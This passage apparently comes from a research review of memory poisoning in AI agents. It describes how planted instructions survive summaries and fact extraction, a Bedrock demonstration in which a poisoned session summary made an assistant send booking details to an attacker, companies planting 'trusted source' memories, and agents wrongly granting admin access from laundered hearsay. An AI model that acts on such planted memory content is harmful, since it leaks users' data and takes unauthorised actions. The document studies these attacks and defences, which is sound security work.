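The summaries lost many facts despite a prompt to preserve every name, number and date. Newer models were much better at keeping a notebook, but the newer Claude model's summaries lost more facts than the older one's. Planted content therefore survives reliably in saved notes mainly when a capable model maintains them.

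In one example, a user mentioned in session 4 being loyal to a cosmetics brand and never brought it up again. GPT-4o mini saved this in the notebook as a note about a preferred store for skincare products. By session 12, the only note containing the word "cosmetics" was about a neighbour's favourite brand. When the researchers asked for the user's brand, the agent gave the neighbour's, although the correct name was still in the notebook. After session 24, the model deleted 86 notes in a single update and left 5. Later notes mentioned only other people's brands, and by session 40 the agent was giving the favourite of the user's college roommate.

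GPT-6 Luna's summary also lost this fact, but through truncation. The sentence about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the summary at session 8 to 93% at session 30, because new material kept being added ahead of it. Every rewrite between sessions 31 and 35 exceeded the length limit, so the program cut the excess from the end, and the sentence was gone by session 35. A planted sentence could disappear in the same way without the model classifying it as suspicious or useless.

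In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied lessons instead of facts about a user. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without memory, then had it write lessons from the correct solutions. The model still solved 100% when it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, but only 52.6% when it updated the lessons after each puzzle and went through the set ten times. The solutions were correct and the puzzles were the same, so the drop came from the way the model wrote and rewrote its lessons.

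The researchers repeated the test ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten.

The order and grouping of records also affected the lessons. On simulated household tasks, updating the lessons in small batches gave success rates 17 to 38 points lower than writing them from the whole collection at once. Lessons were better when the model handled one type of task at a time, and they got worse faster when each batch mixed several types. The same planted record could therefore lead to different lessons depending on which other records the model processed with it.

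Stronger agents declined too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its own memory and tested it with four models. All four improved at first, then got worse. With GPT-5.5, accuracy went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then down to 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its starting point. The researchers also tested seven existing memory frameworks, including Letta, and each got worse after its peak in at least one setting.

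Another comparison separates the ways an update can do harm. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% on the puzzles when it could edit old lessons and 64.0% when it could only add and delete them. When it could only add lessons, it scored 50.0% if it saw the old ones while writing and 70.0% if it did not. Keeping the raw records gave 76.6%. The researchers call editing in place the most damaging single step, but seeing old lessons lowered the score about as much as editing them did. For propagation, this means that old entries can affect new ones even in a memory where nothing is rewritten.

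The study measures how well the agent solves tasks, and a memory can score badly because it contains bad advice that persists, so the results don't show that rewriting simply cleans a memory out. In a simulated web shop, one stored procedure kept sending the agent to the next page of results when it should have bought the item, and removing that procedure improved the success rate. The researchers also found that rewriting often strips a lesson of the conditions under which it applies. A planted preference about printer toner could therefore become one that applies to all office supplies.

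### What kinds of planted text would last

The best evidence on which instructions survive a summary comes from ordinary users' requests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted instructions such as "don't act until I tell you to" into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and had models summarise the conversations. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. In a test with an email inbox, this kind of loss led an agent that never deleted messages without permission before the summary to do so in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards.

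In conversations with many tool calls, one open model's summaries kept 9% of plainly worded instructions and 22% of those marked as important. Repeating an instruction helped, up to about 30 mentions, and placing it near the end of the text to be summarised helped in most cases. Models tended to keep preferences most often, though never more than 36% of the time on average, and rules about how to carry out a task least often. This suggests that the office agent's summaries are more likely to keep a planted preference for one supplier than the user's rule to compare prices first.

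Dennis and colleagues found the same ranking after three summaries. With its no-context score subtracted, the model retained about half of what the conversations had taught it about the user's preferences, about a third of the corrections of its mistakes, and 29% of the facts about the project. Preferences are general and come up repeatedly, which may explain both results.

Relevance to the current task probably helps planted content survive summarization more than any of these factors. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), 19 of 20 summaries from live Claude Code sessions kept the planted content. That is far above 17%, perhaps because the content looked like part of the work the agent had to continue. The models tended to label planted instructions as such, but not planted data. In *Compaction Laundering* (2026), coding agents acted on planted text that had reached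 them through a summary.

These results suggest that planted text is more likely to survive summarization if it reads like a general preference or a fact the task needs, and if it comes up again in later messages or is saved in a note. An exact code, a rule with several conditions, or a remark made once and never used again would be more likely to disappear or change. Text that survives may also look more trustworthy than the original. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people found texts more polished and credible after 100 AI rewrites, even though the texts contained less factual information.

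Most of this is inference from harmless content. Zhu, Dennis, Zhang and their colleagues planted nothing hostile, and the main tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues covered a single summary. The brand stayed in the notebook while the agent gave a neighbour's, so finding planted text in memory does not establish that it still affects anything. Yang and colleagues tested planted instructions in Letta over many sessions, but without deleting the source. Measuring residual influence in a recursive summary would require running the usual three groups of agents through ten or more evictions and deleting the source partway through.

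## Poisoned session summaries in deployed assistants

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building assistants on Amazon's cloud, can write a summary at the end of each session and load it into later ones. As in MemGPT, the model's input for each new summary includes its earlier ones. Jay Chen and Royce Lu of Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, used a web page to plant instructions in such a summary (*When AI Remembers Too Much*, 2025).

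### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

Chen and Lu built a travel assistant that could book, look up and cancel trips and read web pages. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with Amazon's default prompts. Each user had a separate memory, so a poisoned summary could affect only that user.

When a Bedrock session ends, either because the user closes it or because it times out, a model receives the whole conversation and writes a summary of what the user wanted and what the assistant did. The default prompt includes an instruction never to forget any detail. The conversation includes tool results, so if the assistant read a web page, the model receives the page's text alongside the user's requests. When the next session starts, Bedrock puts the summary into the system instructions, a part of the prompt that strongly influences what the assistant's model does.

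In the demonstration, the victim asked the assistant to read a page the attacker had prepared. The assistant answered normally, because the hidden text on the page targeted only the summarising step. When the session ended, the model summarised the user's goals and the assistant's actions as usual, but also included the attacker's instructions under an invented topic heading.

A few days later, the victim came back to book another trip. The booking went through, but during the same session the assistant used its web-reading tool to send the booking details to the attacker's server without telling the victim.

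This is a single example, and Chen and Lu give no success rate over repeated attempts. They left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional content filter, switched off. Amazon reviewed the work before publication and replied that customers can easily mitigate the problem by turning on Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails and Bedrock's default check on incoming messages can mitigate this particular attack, but says the underlying problem is that language models in general cannot reliably tell instructions from other text. Chen and Lu report no run with these protections on, so the article does not show how well they would work.

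According to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, Bedrock Agents is now called Bedrock Agents Classic and no longer accepts new customers, though existing customers can keep using it.

### The summary that nobody checked

Nobody tested what would remain after deleting the page, the conversation or the summary. Taking down the web page would not have helped, because the later session used the summary instead of the page.

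Deleting the summary might not have been enough either. Bedrock's long-term memory stores summaries, so the poisoned summary is the source entry here, and any entries derived from it would be summaries of later sessions. When the model summarised the second session, the default prompt would have included the poisoned summary again. That prompt also contains an instruction to record every detail of the assistant's actions, so the new summary could also have recorded the request to the attacker's server. Chen and Lu do not report what the second summary contained.

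AWS's *DeleteAgentMemory* documents a command that accepts a memory identifier and a session identifier, so a tester could easily have deleted the first summary, read the second, and opened a third session to see whether the assistant still sent data out.

Automatic expiry has the same weakness. AWS lets developers keep memory for between 1 and 365 days, with a default of 30. Suppose each summary expires separately, the user returns every three weeks, and each new summary repeats the planted instructions. With the default setting, the original summary would expire after 30 days, but a newer one would always contain the same instructions.

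### Companies that plant recommendations

The Bedrock attack was a demonstration by researchers. *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (Microsoft, 2026) describes ordinary companies that try to plant content in the memories of real users' assistants. They put a button on their website that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prewritten request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

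Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one of the businesses sold security products. In the most aggressive requests, companies tried to store whole sales pitches. Freely available tools generate the buttons, so a company needs little technical skill to create them.

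These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the message, or whether any later recommendation changed. The count also leaves out buttons that people clicked directly on websites. In an illustration with a fictional website, the assistant's list of memories showed the site as a trusted source after a click. Microsoft's most alarming example, a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted memory, is hypothetical.

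How well the requests worked, and for how long, varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The findings are good evidence that companies want this kind of influence, but they don't measure how much of it lasts.

Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the whole memory after clicking a questionable link. It reports no test of whether this works. Deleting the saved memory would leave behind any summaries of chats in which the assistant had already recommended the company. Clearing everything would be safer if it removed those summaries too, but it would also erase the user's real preferences.

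Microsoft also provides search queries that help security staff find the links and the people who clicked them. The queries cannot show whether an assistant saved anything, so someone still has to inspect each user's memory.

A planted memory could also help people other than the company that planted it. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments strangers leave there.

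### Measuring each step of an attack

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often assistants save a planted memory, retrieve it later and act on it. They inserted text into 700 documents, such as news articles, court filings and emails, to make an assistant save a false statement about its user. The statement was a preference, belief or personal fact in 500 cases and concerned how an agent should carry out tasks, such as where to send backups, in the other 200. The assistant read each document while answering an ordinary question about it, and a second model judged whether any saved memory matched the planted statement in meaning.

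When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the false preferences and facts in 99.8% of cases, Kimi K2.6 in 95.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. For statements about agent tasks, the rates were 91.5%, 81.0% and 6.5%, in the same order. In another design, a separate model wrote the memories after reading only the user's question and the assistant's answer. The false statement then had to appear in the answer before it could be saved, and GPT-5.5's rate for preferences and facts fell to 75.0%.

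These rates depend heavily on the product around the model. In a test with 100 documents, an imitation of ChatGPT's set-up led GPT-5.5 to save 97% of the false statements, compared with 3% in an imitation of Claude's and 1% in an imitation of Gemini's. The set-ups differed in their system prompts, their memory tools and how they presented documents to the model. The researchers based parts of the imitations on leaked prompts, so the imitations may not match the real products exactly.

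To check their imitations, the researchers repeated 25 attacks on each of four live websites, choosing attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false memories, Kimi saved 22 and Gemini saved 16. Gemini sometimes reported saving a memory that then did not appear in its list. The results show that the laboratory findings carry over to real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would work, because the researchers selected successful attacks. The live test also covered only whether the assistants saved the memories.

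For the later steps, the researchers started a new session without the document and placed the false memory among harmless ones. A separate model chose which memories to give the agent. It retrieved the false memory for 94–98% of tasks related to that memory and 13–18% of unrelated tasks. Once the memory was in context, agents carried out or attempted the planted action in 60–89% of related tasks and 6–17% of unrelated ones.

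Pulipaka and colleagues think the model treats the false memory as useful background. An agent preparing a backup has a reason to look up where the user wants it sent, so following the planted memory can look like doing the job well.

### Why 60–89% is not an end-to-end rate

The 60–89% range covers only cases where the false memory was already in the agent's context. It excludes documents that never produced a memory and memories that were never retrieved.

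The researchers tested the steps separately because Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved too few false memories about agent tasks to test what happened next. They asked each model directly to save the planted statements, and when a model refused, they used a version that another model had saved. Claude saved only 56.5% of the statements about agent tasks even when asked directly, so its 60% rate of use comes partly from memories it had declined to save.

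For an end-to-end rate, each step has to be conditional on the one before:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{saved and retrieved})$$

In a separate analysis, Pulipaka and colleagues traced the memories that the documents had actually produced into the later session. For related agent tasks, GPT-5.5 saved 79.0% of the false statements, the memory system retrieved 98.7% of those, and the agent used 83.3% of the retrieved ones. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the agent used 65% of all the false statements.

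| Model | Used, if already in context (separate test) | Saved from the document | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 79% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 65% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 83% | 66% |

All figures in the table are for agent tasks related to the false memory. The gap is largest for Claude, which saved only 3 of 100 false statements but then acted on all three. Three cases are far too few to show how it usually treats such memories.

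The paper's best-known figures also come from different tests. The 99.8% is for false preferences and facts, while the 94–98% retrieval and 60–89% use rates are for agent tasks. Multiplying GPT-5.5's 99.8% by its 96% retrieval and 79% use rates would give 76%, which is 11 points too high for agent tasks.

Even the end-to-end rates apply only when the user later asks for something related. For unrelated agent tasks, the success rate was between 0% and 5%. However, a saved memory can persist through many unrelated requests until the user makes a related one, so the chance that it eventually affects a task may be much higher than the chance in any one session.

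Planted memories can also have more effect when an assistant loads all of its memory at once. When the researchers put every memory into the context, as they say ChatGPT does, the attack success rate against GPT-5.5 on unrelated agent tasks rose from 2% to 11%. Both rates count only attacks that had succeeded in writing to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes the same risk in Hermes, an agent that copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. Planted entries consistently influenced later sessions in Hermes, while another agent, OpenClaw, had to search its memory before it could find them.

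### Deleting the document but not the memory

The later sessions in *Hidden in Memory* did not contain the original document, roughly as if a user had deleted a suspicious file but forgotten about the assistant's memory. The false memory was still enough to change the agent's behaviour, which makes this a case of direct persistence.

Pulipaka and colleagues did not delete the false memory and test the assistant again, and they state that they did not systematically evaluate deletion, correction or review by the user. They also did not examine whether the assistant wrote new summaries or memories based on the false one, so the study cannot show how much influence would remain in those after deletion.

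Users may not realise that they have a planted memory to delete. In tests with false preferences and facts, when no memory was saved, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 42% of cases, but GPT-5.5 did so in only 0.4% and usually just answered the question. A user who gets no warning when an attack fails has little reason to check whether another document has planted a memory.

Blocking the memory from being written would avoid the problem, but the defences in the study were unreliable. An optimised warning in the system prompt reduced Kimi's rate for false preferences and facts from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% after the researchers adapted the attack to the warning.

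In the benchmark *MemPoison*, deleting the planted entry corrected more than 90% of the answers it had changed. Unit 42, Microsoft, and Pulipaka and colleagues report no comparable test on a deployed assistant.

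## Hearsay turned into stored fact in Mem0

A Bedrock summary describes a whole session, so a reader can still see roughly who said what. Mem0, the open-source memory layer, breaks conversations into short, separate facts. It can turn a remark that somebody said Alice had been promoted into a plain statement that Alice is an administrator, which then looks like an established record.

### How Mem0 extracts and updates facts

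*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-phase procedure. A language model, GPT-4o mini in the paper's tests, makes the decisions in both phases.

The extraction phase begins when a new pair of messages arrives, usually a user message and the assistant's reply. The model receives the pair along with a summary of the whole conversation and the ten preceding messages, which help it work out what the new messages refer to. It then lists candidate facts from the new pair.

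In the update phase, Mem0 retrieves the ten stored facts most similar to each candidate, and the model picks one of four operations.

| Operation | When the model picks it | Effect on the memory |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | no stored fact says the same thing | the candidate becomes a new entry |
| UPDATE | the candidate adds detail to a stored fact | the candidate replaces the old text under the old identifier, if it is more informative |
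| DELETE | the candidate contradicts a stored fact | the stored fact disappears |
| NOOP | the candidate adds nothing | none |

Chhikara and colleagues did not test planted content, but their procedure could cause two problems for a later clean-up. UPDATE can add a planted detail to an entry that is older than the attack, as can happen in A-MEM. DELETE can remove a true fact because a planted claim contradicts it, and removing the planted claim later does not restore the fact. In the published pseudocode, DELETE doesn't store the new claim either, so there may be no planted entry to find.

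Mem0 has since replaced both phases with a single model call that only adds facts, as described in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026). If a user moves, for example, the old and new addresses both stay in memory. The company says overwriting and deleting sometimes destroyed useful information, and its score on the LoCoMo benchmark rose from 71.4 to 92.5 with the new version.

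A planted claim can therefore no longer erase a true one, but it also stays in memory after a correction. According to Mem0's migration guide, the system relies on retrieval to rank current facts higher, and on expiry dates and the delete function to remove memories. The new version also gives the agent's statements, such as a booking confirmation, the same weight as the user's. If a planted preference leads an agent to order from a certain supplier, Mem0 can store the agent's report of the order as another fact.

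### Losing "for now"

Rewriting a claim can leave it true but change how far a reader should rely on it. A user who says "I am working at Corvida" may be describing a temporary job. "The user works at Corvida" is still true, but it sounds permanent. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Mem0, using DeepSeek V4 Flash to write its memories, made this change in 49 of 128 statements. In two other sets of 128 statements each, it dropped "for now" from 91 notes and "at the moment" from 104, usually leaving only a date.

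Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, rewrote 47 temporary-sounding statements so that they no longer sounded temporary. For 40 of them, the stored text was identical to the text produced from the permanent-sounding version, so nobody could tell from those facts alone which version the user had said.

### Alice's clearance

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens when an agent acts on such a fact. The agent controls access to resources at four levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner) and can grant, deny or escalate each request. Alice is a viewer, but a planted message, written as an ordinary note, reports that she has been promoted to admin. Mem0 uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract a fact from the message. In a later session, the agent receives the stored fact and decides on five requests from Alice. Kwon ran this test ten times with each of five models.

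For comparison, Kwon also stored the message word for word, with its speaker identified, and repeated the test with a label warning that the memory was unverified. The table shows the share of requests that the agent wrongly granted.

| Agent's model | Mem0 | Verbatim | Mem0, with warning | Verbatim, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 72% | 46% | 6% |
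| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 72% | 28% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 72% | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72% | 72% | 34% | 72% |

The 72% figure recurs more because of the mix of requests than because of the models. In a separate check of every level, agents given an unqualified statement that Alice was an admin granted all requests up to admin level and refused only owner-level ones.

Without a warning, skipping consolidation protected only one of the five models. With the warning, it helped four, but the fifth, Qwen, did worse with the original message than with Mem0's version. The average rate of wrong grants with the warning was 38% for Mem0, 37% for LangMem (another library that extracts facts) and 17% for the verbatim store.

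Kwon describes the planted message as a casual, hedged remark, but it was worded as a plain statement, with no "probably" or "I heard" for Mem0 to remove. Mem0 removed the speaker and the setting, so the table does not show what happens when a store strips out a hedge. Kwon's headline laundering rate, 100% for Mem0 and 0% for the verbatim store, counts a memory as laundered if no attribution remains. The verbatim store puts the speaker's name in front of every message, so its rate has to be 0%.

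Kwon also tested hedges more directly by putting different versions of the false claim into the agent's prompt, with no memory system involved. All five models wrongly granted 81% of requests when the claim was stated flatly, and the rate was the same when it cited a forged "system of record". Attributing the claim to a user made a real difference only for Haiku, whose rate fell to 47%. With "probably", the rate fell to zero for both Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the others. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models.

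How certain a claim sounded therefore affected these models more than where it came from, and some hedges had much more effect than others. A memory store that drops "probably" from a claim removes the more useful of these two signals.

The clearest example of hearsay becoming fact comes from Zep, a hosted memory service built on a graph. Kwon gave Zep rumours that twelve people had been promoted, and it stored eleven of them as fact. It did not do this with any of the twelve claims containing "probably". Zep also kept the original messages, but an agent that retrieves only the stored statement does not get them.

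Changing the extraction prompt can help, but it isn't a dependable fix. When Kwon told the extracting model to keep hedges and attributions, wrong grants based on hedged hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, but the agent still acted on claims that were stated confidently to begin with. Panthi and colleagues asked models to preserve tense, which solved the problem for two models and made it worse for two others.

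### Why later steps did not correct the claim

In another set of tests, Kwon gave agents a wrong conclusion without its source and had them use it in several later decisions. The error carried through those decisions on all five models. When the task was to keep a running total, every later total was wrong. This part of the result follows from the test's design, because Kwon had removed the information the agents needed to notice the mistake.

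The evidence that a missing source prevents correction comes from an earlier paper, *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026). Kwon led models to a wrong answer, compressed the conversation into a short memory, and then told them where the error was without giving the right answer. In one example, an order contains 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a correct total of $46. The model has accepted a false subtotal of $27 for the pens, making the total $55. Pointing out that the pen subtotal is wrong does not help if the memory holds only the $55, but the model can recalculate the total if the memory holds the quantities and prices.

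On τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, models recovered in at most 14% of cases when the memory kept only the conclusion, compared with 60–100% when it kept the source instead. Larger models did not overcome the loss, and adding filler text to the shorter memories did not help.

An agent can redo a sum from the prices, but to judge the claim about Alice's clearance it needs the original message, which shows who made the claim and how. The verbatim store kept that message, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it without being warned. Keeping the source therefore makes a correction possible but doesn't ensure that the model will make one.

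Outside evidence worked better. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, they made no wrong grants and still approved legitimate requests. When the original conversation mentioned that Alice had lost her admin role, Mem0 and LangMem stored the change, and the agent made no wrong grants in 16 requests. When the conversation ended before the change, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem, although nobody had planted anything.

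Telling the agent to distrust the memory also stopped the wrong grants, but only because it then escalated every request, including those where the memory was right.

### How often untrusted claims gain authority

Kwon's main test uses a single false claim about one person. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversations to measure the same change more broadly. In one version of each pair, the user states a fact, preference or instruction. In the other, only a tool result or the assistant states it, and the user never adopts it. The researchers gave both versions to seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions. They adapted most of the instructions from existing systems but did not run those systems themselves.

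In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim that the user had not made or accepted was stored as if it had the user's authority. The other combination stored none of these claims at all. On average, the models stored 17.8% of the claims with the user's authority, stored 8.2% with their source intact and left out 74%. About two thirds of the claims that reached memory were therefore wrongly given the user's authority.

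Models stored 7.6% of the hearsay claims as fact under instructions based on Mem0's older design, and 17.1% under instructions based on its newer, add-only design. The newer design's rate may be higher simply because it stores more, not because it is worse at preserving sources. Under a minimal prompt, forcing the models to store the claim raised the rate from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the source lowered it to 9.9%, and the models still stored almost as many claims.

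The researchers next gave agents stored claims with no sign of their source. The agents acted on the claim in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorised the action and in 49.4% of cases where the user had. Since the text was the same in both, the agents could not tell the cases apart. Naming the source in the text lowered the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5%.

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied more dangerous actions, such as payments, deletions and password changes. Their agents read untrusted content during one task, a model rewrote it as a memory, and the agents retrieved that memory during a later task. Agents without a content filter took harmful actions in 93.3% of synthetic cases. Agents with a filter did so in 51.8% of cases derived from recorded agent runs. The difference doesn't measure the filter's benefit, because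 the two figures come from different sets of cases.

| Test cases | Number of attacks | No defence | Content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30 | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| Synthetic, with more indirect wording | 30 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| New scenarios using AgentDojo's tools | 96 | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Derived from recorded AgentDojo runs | 629 | 100% | 51.8% |

AgentDojo is a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. The two rates within each row can be compared. The filter prevented most attacks in the first set, none in the second and about half in the last. It also blocked half of the legitimate actions in the first set and 23% in the last. The 93.3% is based on only 30 cases, all with memories written by one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

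Memories that rarely lead to harmful actions in a test can still be unsafe. In the 96 AgentDojo scenarios, the other five models that wrote memories led to harmful actions in only 5–13% of cases, but at least 96% of their memories presented outside content as the user's own history or an approved procedure. An agent could still act on one of these memories in a later task.

### Deleting a claim that no longer names its source

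Deleting the planted message about Alice from the chat log would not have changed what Kwon's agent read in the later session, because the agent saw only the fact that Mem0 had extracted from that message. If the application keeps no chat log, the extracted fact is the source entry, and deleting it would end the direct persistence.

The fact is harder to find once it is stored without its source. In the pseudocode for Mem0's 2025 design, an entry has an identifier, a text and the operation that created it, but no field for the original message. A search for entries from a particular web page or sender would therefore miss it. A search for Alice's name would return the entry, but it would look like any other record of a promotion.

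The fact can also appear to have independent support. One planted message could produce both an extracted fact and a line in the conversation summary. If the agent later tells somebody that Alice has admin access, the new version of Mem0 may store that statement too. An administrator would then find three entries that agree, with nothing to show that they all come from one message. If the message were later deleted, the administrator might even see this agreement as a reason to keep the claim. Kwon's directory test worked because the directory was independent of the memory.

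None of these studies deleted a source and tested the agent again, so they give no figure for residual influence.

### Storing source and trust with each memory

Xu and colleagues propose a firewall that records where each memory came from and checks this before the agent acts. The platform writes the record, so the model that rewrites the memory cannot change it. The trust levels run from unknown through external content, trusted tools, user history and user confirmation to the system itself. For a claim $q$ that rests on a set of observations $\text{supp}(q)$, the rule is

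$$\text{authority}(q) \leq \min_{o \in \text{supp}(q)} \text{authority}(o)$$

A claim can therefore be trusted no more than its least trusted source, unless the user explicitly confirms it for a specific purpose. In the office example, the planted supplier preference would still count as external however often the model summarised it. The agent could use it to look up products but not to place an order. Purchases, messages, deletions and password changes require a recorded confirmation from the user.

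The firewall stopped every harmful action in the tests and, with complete records, let through all the confirmed legitimate ones. It had no failures on the 629 attacks from recorded runs, which puts the true failure rate below about 0.5% for attacks of that kind. However, the researchers had given a confirmation to every legitimate high-risk action and to none of the attacks, and the firewall uses that information to decide. The result shows that the rule works when the labels are right, but getting them right in a real product is harder.

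The check added only about 0.15 milliseconds per case in a small test. The bigger drawback is that the firewall blocks some legitimate actions when information is missing. When 20% of source records were missing, it allowed 81% of legitimate actions. When the memory also contained 20 irrelevant entries and the agent retrieved only ten, it allowed 79%, because the retrieved entries sometimes didn't include the user's confirmation. Wrong labels are more dangerous than missing ones. Forging 10% of the confirmations let through 8.8% of attacks, and marking 10% of risky actions as harmless let through 11.2%.

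Zhan and colleagues tested a version in which a model works out the label from the conversation. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while successful authorised actions went from 139 to 140. But their rule treats anything the user says as authorised, so Kwon's planted note, which entered the memory as a user message, would probably have received the highest label.

Both defences control what an agent does with a memory but don't remove the memory. Xu and colleagues do not cover harm from a series of actions that are each low-risk, and a planted claim can still affect an answer or a recommendation that needs no confirmation. A label such as "external" narrows the search for entries to delete, but removing everything that came from one message also requires every entry derived from it to include that message's identifier.

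## One planted instruction followed through five memory systems

The experiments above used different tasks and attacks, so their success rates cannot be used to rank the memory designs. In MemoryDojo (November 2026), Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks on five memory systems and planted one instruction per run. For every later session, they recorded whether the planted text came back through direct persistence, propagation or both.

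### The test runs

The researchers took 97 kinds of task from AgentDojo in four domains: office work, travel, banking and the workplace messaging service Slack. They chained these into 155 trajectories, each a fixed sequence of sessions with one task per session. Of these trajectories, 93 stay within one domain and have 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the four domains and last up to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 use the same mixed sequences, but the agent's memory first takes in about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation.

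In the standard runs, the researchers append an instruction to a single tool result in the first session. As an example of the danger, they describe an email with the false claim that the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. The attacker does nothing after that, and the user's later requests are ordinary tasks. Each session starts with a fresh context window that holds only the request and whatever the memory system retrieves, so the instruction can affect a later task only through memory.

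In the main tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, both ran the agent and wrote the memories.

### How the five systems store and link text

| System | What it stores after a session | What the agent receives before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | one note per session, with links to similar notes | up to 5 notes, including linked ones |
| Graphiti | the session text, plus entities and the facts that connect them | up to 10 facts |
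| Letta | conversation history, archival passages and core blocks | all core blocks, plus up to 5 results from each of two searches |
| Mem0 | extracted facts | up to 20 facts |
| Memora | facts, short tags and session episodes | facts from a search that starts with 10, plus linked episodes |

This section uses the newer version of Mem0, which only adds facts. Letta's core blocks are its version of MemGPT's working context, so they appear in every prompt.

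Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, borrowed from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping many small notes that refer to one another. Besides its keywords, tags and description, each note keeps the original text and a timestamp. When a new note $m_n$ arrives, the system finds the set $N$ of existing notes most similar to it, and the model decides which of them to link. The model then reconsiders each similar note $m_j$ in turn:

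$$m_j^* = \text{LLM}(m_n,\; N \setminus \{m_j\},\; m_j)$$

The result $m_j^*$ replaces $m_j$. Planted content can spread between old notes through the middle term. When the model rewrites a harmless note, its prompt also contains the other similar notes, one of which may be the planted one. The new session that triggered the rewrite need not contain anything planted.

Graphiti is the graph engine inside Zep, the memory service that stored rumours of promotions as fact. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) explains that Graphiti keeps the full text of each message as an "episode". A model extracts entities, such as people and companies, from each episode, along with facts that connect two entities. If a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti keeps the old fact but gives it an end date. Facts and episodes are linked in both directions, so a program can look up every fact that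 came from a given episode. Summaries are harder to trace because one summary can combine text from many episodes. Graphiti updates an entity's summary when the entity comes up again, and it also summarises whole groups of related entities.

*Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft, is meant to keep details without scattering them over many small entries. Each entry has a label, called the primary abstraction, and a value that holds the details. The system compares new information's label with existing ones, and a model decides whether a close match is about the same thing. If so, the system merges the new details into the old entry and may revise the label. Otherwise it creates a new entry.

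Memora also gives entries "cue anchors", short tags that several entries can share. In an example from Microsoft's article *Memora*, an entry records new project dates that Dave and Sarah agreed. A search can reach it through a tag about Dave's update or one about the prototype schedule. Every entry also belongs to an episode, which holds either a summary or the raw text of the conversation the entry came from. During retrieval, a model can search again with a different query, follow links to more entries, or stop.

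Merging reduces the number of entries. Microsoft reports that Memora stored 344 entries per LoCoMo conversation, compared with 651 for Mem0. But each entry then mixes more sources, so if planted text ends up in an entry about a real project, deleting the entry also deletes the project's real details.

### What the benchmark counts

The insertion rate is the share of runs in which the memory contains the planted instruction after the first session, whether word for word, reworded or in part. The retrieval rate is the share of all later sessions in which at least one returned entry contains the instruction. Behavioural reach has two versions: the share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the instruction, and the share of runs in which it did so at least once after the first session.

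Yang and colleagues sort the sessions in which the agent received planted text from memory into three groups. In the first, all of that text came from entries that the system wrote or changed during the first session ("source only"). In the second, all of it came from entries that the system wrote or changed later ("descendants only"). In the third, the agent received text from both kinds of entry. The descendant share is the proportion of these sessions that fall in the second or third group, where the agent received at least one descendant.

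The descendant share leaves out derived entries from the first session, such as a core block in Letta, because everything written in that session counts as source. In Mem0, every source entry is an extracted fact.

### Results within one domain

The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 single-domain trajectories.

| System | Inserted (runs) | Retrieved (later sessions) | Source only | Descendants only | Both | Acted on (later tasks) | Acted on at least once (runs) |
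|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
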